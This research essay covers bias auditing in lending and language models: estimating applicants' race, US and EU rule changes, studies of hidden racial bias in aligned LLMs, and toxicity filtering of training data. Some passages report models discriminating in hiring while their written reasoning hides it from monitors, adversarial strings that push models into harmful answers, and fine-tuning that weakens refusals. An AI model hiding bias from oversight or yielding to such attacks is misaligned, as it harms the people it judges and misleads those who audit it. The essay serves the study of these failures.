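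The labels gave wrong results partly because they left some applicants out. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. A high threshold for assigning labels keeps the applicants in those tracts and discards many who lived elsewhere, so it makes these groups' approval rates look lower than they are. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased this error and raised the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%.

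Weighting erred for the same reason that it gives 14.4 in the invented example. It assumes that lenders approve neighbours at the same rate regardless of race, but most people in the data lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, however, labelling could err in either direction, and the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

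The truth may not lie between the two figures, as the example of the invented lender shows. Here "labelling" means assigning everyone to the larger group in their postcode.

| Who decides | True gap | Labelling | Weighting | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past officers | 40 | 24 | 14.4 | −16 to 64 |
| Lottery at 72% and 48% | 14.4 | 24 | 14.4 | −16 to 64 |
| Blind model that approves only postcode 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 | exactly 60 |

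Both estimates are too low for the officers. For the blind model, the weighting estimate is exactly right and the labelling estimate is 40 points too high. The auditor gets identical figures for the officers and the lottery, although the officers' true gap is nearly three times as large as the lottery's.

These errors could lead a regulator to accuse an innocent lender if they exaggerate the gap, or to let a guilty one off if they understate it. Any single estimate rests on assumptions that the lender can dispute, so Kallus and colleagues recommend that auditors report the whole range of possible gaps. This is more honest, but the mortgage evidence suggests that auditors will often have to report that the data can't settle the matter.

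### What lenders and developers may record

Both teams could check their estimates because US mortgage lenders generally have to record race. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* attributes this duty to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders usually may not record race for car loans, credit cards or student loans, so auditors in those markets rely most on estimates and have the most difficulty checking them.

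A 2010 law requires lenders to collect data on small-business loan applications, but the rule that puts it into practice has been delayed. The CFPB says lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the latest version.

Collecting data on race and sex matters less if no one has a legal reason to look at it. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which roughly means intentionally treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another. Using a model that never receives race is unlikely to be disparate treatment in any obvious way, so a complaint about its results would usually be about disparate impact.

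Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such complaints. In 2025 President Trump ordered them to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include disparate-impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB then removed the effects test through its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), notes that the bureau had never before held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate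 impact*.

The change faces challenges in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a lawsuit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which helps to represent them. NCLC's legal library describes a separate case in Washington, DC, that also seeks to overturn the rule.

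Mortgage lenders still have to record race while these cases proceed, but federal regulators have less use for the records now that the CFPB no longer relies on statistical gaps to establish discrimination under the Act.

The European Union has moved towards letting more people look for bias. Article 10(5) of its AI Act allowed developers of high-risk AI systems, including most systems that score individuals' credit, to process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, which falls under the ordinary data protection rules.

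The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. According to the law firm COBALT, it came into force on 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. The preamble explains that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and that discrimination can also come from systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits.

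Under the strict safeguards, an organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The last two conditions protect the people concerned but may make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on sharing could prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data at all, and a company that has deleted its records can't easily check whether the bias has come back.

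The wider permission also doesn't require anyone to use it. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the same reform delayed many high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028. The permission already applies so that developers can prepare. A European lender may therefore be allowed to look for racial bias before it has to. A US mortgage lender, by contrast, must collect the data even though federal regulators have lost much of their interest in the results.

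### Keeping the record away from the decision

There are good reasons not to collect this information. A database of people's race or religion could leak, and whoever holds it might use it to discriminate, as the Federal Reserve feared lenders would. Many people would also rather not answer. Kallus and colleagues note that US health plans lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination. If the most fearful people leave the question blank, the records will miss some of the people an auditor most needs to count.

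Estimating race doesn't entirely avoid these problems. BISG assigns a probable race to people who were never asked, including those who would have refused to answer, and some of its estimates are wrong.

The argument about misuse applies mainly to giving the information to whoever makes the decision, so an auditor can hold it instead. US mortgage rules only partly separate the two roles, because the lender collects applicants' answers itself and has to keep them out of its decisions. A regulator or independent body could hold the answers, as long as applicants trusted it more than they trust the lender.

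Cryptography may make it possible to check for discrimination without anyone holding a readable list of people's race or sex. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) propose using secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that let several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

In a simplified version for the invented lender, each applicant's phone could record 1 for group A or 0 for group B, then split that number into two parts. For an A applicant, it might pick 7,310 at random, send that to the lender, and send 2,691 to the regulator. The two parts add up to 10,001, whose last four digits, 0001, give the original 1. Either part alone looks random and reveals nothing about the applicant.

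The lender tells the regulator which 600 people it approved. The lender and the regulator each add up their own numbers for those people, and they combine only the two sums. The last four digits of the result are 0400, so 400 of the approved applicants belonged to group A. The same calculation for all 1,000 applicants gives 500. The auditor can work out that the officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, without learning any individual's group.

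Kilbertus's thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) summarises a method by Kilbertus and colleagues that would also let developers train a fair model on encrypted attributes, and let others verify its decisions without the developer having to disclose the model. The thesis presents this as a way to resolve a conflict between two legal aims, since developers must not consider the sensitive attribute if they are to avoid disparate treatment, but must examine it to avoid disparate impact.

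Encryption can't make applicants answer honestly, or answer at all. In the simplified scheme, the lender and the regulator could also pool their numbers and recover everyone's group. A total for a very small set of people can expose them too, since a total for one approved applicant is that person's answer. Even if the technique works in theory, someone has to run it. Chen and colleagues, who cited *Blind Justice*, gave the lack of secure protocols as a reason why auditors still had to guess people's race.

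A US car lender might be able to use such a scheme under the self-test exception. It could then measure its racial gap accurately, at least among the people who answered.

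## What happens when a language model stops noticing race?

A language model can overlook race even when nobody has hidden it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that this happened to Meta's Llama 3 models during alignment, the post-training developers use to make a model follow chosen values. Alignment made the larger of two models much less likely to agree with racial stereotypes stated openly in a prompt, but more likely to pair the word "black" with guns, guilt and unpleasantness.

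They argue that the aligned model treated "black" as a colour, so its training against racial stereotypes had no effect. Unlike fairness through unawareness, which a developer chooses, this blindness would be a side effect of training. It could still weaken oversight, because a model needs to recognise a sensitive subject if it has to decide for itself when to hold back.

### Direct and indirect questions

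Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their views, from implicit bias, the automatic associations that appear in indirect tasks. The best-known indirect task, the Implicit Association Test, times people as they sort words into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "insects" shares a key with "unpleasant" than with "pleasant" presumably associates insects with unpleasantness. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, recount a long dispute over what such scores mean. Some psychologists take them as evidence of hidden prejudice, while others think they mainly reflect which things people have often encountered together.

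Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts that test a model for the same stereotypes both implicitly and explicitly. One implicit prompt lists "walkman" and "grenade" and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The matching explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees that white is more related to grenade and black to walkman. The prompts cover weapons, guilt and general unpleasantness. Each has four variations that change the wording and word order, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing.

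The researchers gave these prompts to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which had the same pretraining. They counted how often each version linked "black" with the negative word. An unbiased model should score about 0% on the explicit prompts, because it rejects the stereotypes, and about 50% on the implicit ones, because it has to choose some pairing.

Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the aligned one, while implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A tester who asked only direct questions would have concluded that alignment had removed most of the bias.

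Two variations suggest why. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. When they told it to consider black and white only as colours, it made the stereotypical pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no instruction.

### How activation patching works

Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B to see how the models represented the two words. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and observing what changes.

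They began with a question that asks what a placeholder word refers to, race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. (They used "something" as the placeholder because it left the two answers most evenly matched.) Next they ran an implicit prompt and saved the activations for "black" and "white" at one layer. They then asked the question again, but overwrote the activations for "something" with the saved ones. If those activations encode a colour, the answer "color" should become more likely. The researchers repeated this with activations from every layer, averaged the changes, and calculated

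race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

For example, if patching raises the probability of "color" by 12 percentage points and lowers that of "race" by 7, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the activations suggest color more than race.

| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", purely as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
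| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |

The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary implicit prompts, nearly the same as when the prompt specified colours. Its score for names shows that it could represent race when the context made race obvious.

The base model's score of −0.022 is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model represented both meanings, but it scored about the same for names like DeShawn, which hardly suggest a colour. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so patching may have had little effect on this one's answers. If so, the scores show that the aligned model represented the words as colours, but not that it had represented race before alignment.

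A further experiment on the 70B models gives some evidence of a real change. The researchers had each model describe its own activations for "black" and "white", then sorted the descriptions. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74% fewer descriptions involving race. But it also produced about 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where its bias was low. A model that has learned to avoid talking about race might also mention it less often even if its activations still encode it.

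### Putting race back

If blindness to race causes the stereotyped answers, restoring awareness of race should reduce them. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the aligned 8B model, which started with an implicit bias of 97.3%.

The researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white", then inserted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. This reduced implicit bias to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, which suggests that the racial meaning has to be present before the model has largely determined its answer.

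Implicit bias fell to 42.4% after the model was fine-tuned on 431 examples in which an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" received a reply about race. It fell less, to 58.7%, when only the late layers were changed.

Making race more prominent in a model's processing reduced its explicit bias, although it could plausibly have increased it. The researchers also used BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

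| Layers fine-tuned | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | Failed to give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The last column shows that some fine-tuned models replied with a positive statement about the subject instead of choosing an answer, even when the question contained enough information to determine it. Changing only the early layers largely avoided this problem.

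The fine-tuning result is probably less informative than it looks. One training reply includes the claim that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Such examples teach the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of a word. The scoring also counts any response that shows no bias as unbiased, so a model that avoided the question would appear to improve. Inserting activations is a cleaner test because it changes only how the model represents two words, but it left implicit bias well above 50%.

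Neither intervention shows that recognising race triggers a safeguard. The inserted activations might have reduced bias only because they replaced the colour's unpleasant associations with something else. If inserting them into the base model, which has had no safety training, reduced bias just as much, safeguards could not be the explanation. Sun and colleagues intervened only on the aligned model. That model was also a poor example of working safeguards, since it still showed 61.1% explicit bias, compared with 8.13% for the 70B version.

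### Is it racial bias to pair "black" with "revolver"?

A sceptic could say the aligned model did nothing wrong. Many revolvers are black, and phrases like "black market" have nothing to do with race. If the model reads "black" as a colour, its answer may be weak evidence of how it would treat a Black person. The below-chance result for names strengthens this objection.

Sun and colleagues judge bias from the perspective of someone reading the model's answer, and count an association as biased if it could plausibly be about race. That standard is reasonable for offensive output, because a reader who sees "black" next to "criminal" can't inspect the model's activations, but it is a weak basis for predicting discrimination. The study also covers only one family of models and one ambiguous pair of words, so it can't show how often alignment causes this blindness to race.

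There is better evidence that models can pass direct tests and still discriminate. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight aligned models for 21 stereotypes and found 19 of them in word associations. GPT-4 answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ questions that lacked the necessary information. But when asked to label 16 words, it assigned all eight pleasant ones to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

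The models' associations were weaker for African and Arab names than for the word "black", which fits the sceptic's account. But ambiguity about colour can't explain why GPT-4 was more likely to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs when it had to match two candidates to two positions.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, compared models before and after alignment, which Bai and colleagues did not do. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral on human preferences and measured, without mentioning race, which traits each model associated with African American English and with standard English. These covert associations barely changed, while associations with named racial groups shifted more. Their training was much less extensive than Meta's, but the results suggest that alignment need not increase hidden bias and may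 often leave it about the same.

Alignment can also make race matter more. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their aligned versions on hiring decisions, with the candidate's race stated in the profile. Alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413%. Across all the aligned models in the study, Black candidates were chosen 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones. So aligned models are not generally blind to race, and the blindness in Llama 3 may depend on an ambiguous prompt.

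Recognising race doesn't guarantee a sensible response either. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked a model to guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, with help from another participant's report. They changed only the description of that participant. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, set to high reasoning effort, treated the report as worthless 46% of the time when the participant was described as Black and 9% of the time when the participant was described as white.

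When the model did assess the reports, it trusted Black participants slightly more, so an auditor who looked only at those cases would have missed the harm. When the same model, at low effort, was told to treat the description as irrelevant, it disregarded between 63% and 93% of the reports from every group. Other models behaved differently, and Anthropic's Opus 5 never dismissed a report in this way.

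### Time to reason

A chain of thought might let a model notice a stereotype before it answers. Apsel and Jones tested this with Bai and colleagues' word association test, which scores bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.130 for OpenAI's models and from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

Links between race and guilt weakened most, and those involving skin tone least. Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin tone links changed so little because "dark" and "light" have prominent meanings unrelated to people. That fits the idea that a model has to recognise a social subject before it can correct itself. Reasoning also made no significant difference to associations that involve no social group, such as linking "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones.

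This indirectly supports Sun and colleagues' mechanism. Apsel and Jones did not check the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed race, and for OpenAI they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Llama, the family in which Sun and colleagues found blindness to race, showed no benefit.

### Erasing race can also work

The usual remedy, concept erasure, is almost the reverse of what Sun and colleagues tried. A developer finds the part of a model's activations that encodes a concept such as race and removes or neutralises it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a version of this to correct hiring decisions.

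In one study, language models looked fair in simple hiring tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company, the models favoured Black candidates and women, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts told them not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a monitor that read it would have found nothing wrong.

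To neutralise race, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that encodes race. They then adjusted every activation v while the model was reading a CV:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points in the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates averaged 2 on this measure and white candidates 6, the adjustment would set everyone to 4. Train-then-mask similarly gives every applicant the same recorded race.

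In four open models, the gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points. The method worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Erasure is sometimes less reliable. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for race in the activations of Gemma 2B, a small Google model that favoured white and Asian college applicants. On their 0-to-50 scale, racial inequality fell from 13.54 to 5.75 when they replaced the racial part of the activations with an average, and to 2.60 when they deleted that part. But in a hiring task, deletion made the model useless because it rejected every applicant, even though this treated all races equally. The averaging method also failed when they simply presented the college applications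 as bulleted lists.

The hiring and word-pairing results are compatible because race affected the model differently in each test. In the hiring tests, the model's representation of race was changing its decisions, so neutralising that representation removed most of the gap. In the word-pairing test, the unpleasant associations were also with the colour itself, so they persisted when the racial meaning was absent. That meaning might have led the model to avoid them.

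This explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could erase race from a model during the word-pairing task, and strengthen it during the hiring task, to see whether bias rises in both. They would also need their own record of race. Karvonen and Marks could measure whether erasure had worked because they still knew which candidates had names and colleges that signalled they were Black after neutralising that information inside the model.

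## Does removing toxic text from training weaken a model's ability to recognise it?

Data filtering can also leave a model less able to recognise a sensitive subject. Many developers remove insults, threats, profanity and sexual content, which researchers collectively call "toxic" text, from the web pages they use for training. They do this to stop the model from producing such text, but someone may later use the same model to decide whether a comment is abusive.

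Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare several choices about data, including toxicity filters. They scored documents with Perspective API, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. They then removed every document that scored above a threshold from C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained a new model on the rest. They repeated this with stricter thresholds and tried an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents.

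The researchers measured toxic generation by having each model continue a set of prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three collections of toxic and harmless text, then tested how often it scored a toxic text higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Pairs ranked correctly (average) | Change in identification | Change in toxic generation |
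|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 90.1% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 88.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 88.1% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 87.5% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 87.3% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 84.3% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The model that produced the least toxic text was also the worst at identifying it, and the inverse filter gave the best identification on all four test sets. But most of the effects on identification were small. Removing all text with a toxicity score above 0.5 cut toxic generation by 35% and identification by only 1.8%. Every model was trained on labelled examples before the test, which probably made up for much of what the filter removed.

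The strictest filter did more damage than the 5.2% figure suggests, raising the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 11.1% to 15.7%. Most of the extra errors came from DynaHate, a collection designed to be hard for classifiers. Correct rankings fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on one DynaHate test, but by less than one point on Toxigen, which contains subtle statements about minorities. A developer who tested the model only on Toxigen would have missed nearly all of the loss.

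Differences of a point or two on a single test mean little. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on individual tests but by only about 0.1 on average.

The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, so the model might have done worse because it had less training data. Other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. A filter that kept only text resembling Wikipedia and books removed more than half of C4, yet improved identification by 1.8%. In a second dataset, removing books (7% of the text) reduced identification by 1.3%, while removing biomedical papers (15%) reduced it by 0.2%. Books contain a lot of profanity and sexual content, which may explain the larger drop, but they also differ from biomedical papers in many other ways.

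Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already found a similar loss at the AI company DeepMind. They trained a probe on a 1.4-billion-parameter model to detect toxic text. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.78 when the model was trained on ordinary C4 and 0.73 when it was trained on a strictly filtered version. The filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as one a third of its size, so the lack of data may explain much of the drop here.

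### How rare concepts become entangled

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest why a model that has read little toxic text might have a poor grasp of it. Other concepts, like race in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, often correspond to directions in a model's activations. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

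E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all j ≠ i

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. We take the absolute value because concepts with opposite directions share a line, so changing one also changes the other.

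Suppose a model has to represent toxicity, medicine and sport as lines in two dimensions. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60° apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If medicine and sport are instead only 20° apart, with toxicity at 80° to both, toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

A simple detector measures how far the activations point in the toxicity direction. Given a harmless medical text with a strength of 1 in the medicine direction, it would read 0.5 in the even arrangement and 0.17 in the other. With less interference, the detector can use a lower threshold and catch more toxic text without more false alarms. Suppressing toxicity also does less damage to everything else, because subtracting one unit of toxicity from the activations shifts the medicine reading by 0.17 units instead of 0.5.

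To test whether rarity causes entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny four-dimensional models on 12 artificial sequences, which stood in for concepts. However 12 directions are arranged in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The sequences came from three sources, and the researchers varied how often one source appeared. When its sequences were rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

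### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version had the same amount of clean text from C4, which avoids one problem with filtering experiments. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

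When given four examples and asked for a yes-or-no answer, the models detected toxic text better as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. The researchers also trained probes to detect toxic text from the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. With 25% 4chan in the training data, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none. But the number of especially accurate heads also grew, and a developer would use those heads to control the model.

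The researchers did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B itself. The higher probe accuracy fits their explanation, but it could also be because the model learned more slurs. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, they counted about 6 toxic ones in the clean model and 11 in the model trained with 4chan data.

Steering means shifting a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried instructing the models to be respectful, and training them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

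| Treatment | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
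| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. Under steering, the benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, then shrank as the share grew.

The comparison somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same steering setting also did more damage to its general ability than to the clean model's. A fairer test compares models with about the same loss, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 versus 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

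The extra damage is also hard to reconcile with the entanglement explanation, which predicts that suppressing a well-separated concept disturbs other concepts less. Perhaps the same setting moved the two models' activations by different amounts. The DPO results are more convincing because toxicity fell on both tests and the losses were nearly equal.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the models produce harmful answers by adding computer-generated strings of text to 200 requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

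The advantage lasts only while the steering is on. Anyone who can turn it off gets a more toxic model than if the developer had trained on clean data.

### Explaining harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer might be able to teach a model about abuse without giving it raw 4chan posts. *Safety Pretraining* tests this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained several models on different selections of it. After giving all the models the same safety training, they fine-tuned them briefly on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

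| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less robust. Rewriting moderately harmful text to explain the harm worked better than keeping or deleting the text. For example, the researchers turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

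Before the mathematics training, all the models had refused nearly every harmful request. A developer who tested them then would have seen no difference between the models trained on filtered data and those trained on unfiltered data.

These figures measure how often models complied, not whether they recognised the requests as harmful. The researchers suggest that the filtered model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material, which is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The last two rows are even weaker evidence about recognition, because refusals and moral lessons teach the desired behaviour directly.

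Another experiment in *Safety Pretraining* relied more directly on recognition, in effect using the model as its own monitor. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to predict the marker in such passages. When the model later wrote an answer, a search program compared several continuations at each step and discarded the half in which the marker was most likely to come next. This reduced the success rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, so recognition seems to last better when a model learns it early.

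Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied how early they introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers to models of the same size. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe immediately after pretraining. A linear probe could more cleanly separate safe from harmful web text using the activations of models trained on the other material earlier.

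However, the models with the clearest separation were not always the safest. With ordinary text generation, it was usually best to start with safe text alone and add the other material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Including everything from the start worked best with the search program, which made use of the model's clearer recognition of harm by checking for the marker.

### Would larger models show the same effect?

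Longpre, Li, Sam and their respective colleagues all experimented on models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments at a much larger scale. Sam and colleagues' work also isn't an independent replication of *Safety Pretraining*, because the two teams overlap.

Using larger models could strengthen or weaken the case for filtering. A large model trained on far more text might learn to recognise abuse from the small amount that any filter misses, so filtering would do less harm to recognition. Or large models might be better able to train on bad text without getting worse, which would make filtering less useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, concluding that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". But it studied filters for low-quality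 text and did not examine toxicity.

Some evidence from larger models favours filtering, at least if the goal is to stop a model producing harmful text. *DATE-LM* (2025) added a small proportion of unsafe examples to the training of three models. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, then gave unsafe answers 86% of the time on one test, compared with 62% without them. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that training on 4chan made the untreated model more toxic. *DATE-LM* did not test whether the unsafe examples also made the models better at recognising harm or easier to correct.

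The results may also not apply to other kinds of harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text about AI systems, where models benefited from training on examples of AIs making good high-stakes decisions. It adds that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering can durably remove technical knowledge but works poorly against tendencies such as toxicity.

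### Whom the filters remove

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text. While building the filter for *Safety Pretraining*, the researchers tried a language model that gave a student's article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation. They rejected that model, but filters in common use also make mistakes, which affect some groups more than others.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web text containing about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people per sample. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The other four toxicity filters removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. They too generally removed more mentions of women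 than of men, but showed no consistent pattern by origin.

Some of these removals were probably intended. The most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer might reasonably want less pornography in the training data. But the filtered data is less representative of women's lives, even if each removal looks sensible.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same list of banned words accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, because it lacked terms associated with transgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered text they reviewed. That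 figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Removing harmless text about a group could make a model worse at recognising abuse of that group, as well as reducing the group's representation in the training data. If most of the remaining text containing the word "transgender" is abuse that the filter missed, the model may have trouble distinguishing an insult from an ordinary sentence. The two audits examined text but did not train models on it, so they can't show whether this happens.

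Welbl and colleagues trained models on filtered text and found that filtering harmed predictions more for text about or by some groups than others. Their original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on the text about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Predictions also worsened more for African-American English than for the English more typical of white Americans, although the original model was already much worse at African-American English.

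The same errors can mislead whoever checks the finished model. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score what the models wrote. In models with strong measures against toxicity, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as highly toxic were harmless according to human raters. For the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". An auditor who trusted those scores might recommend a stricter filter, which would remove more harmless writing about gay people from the next model's training data.

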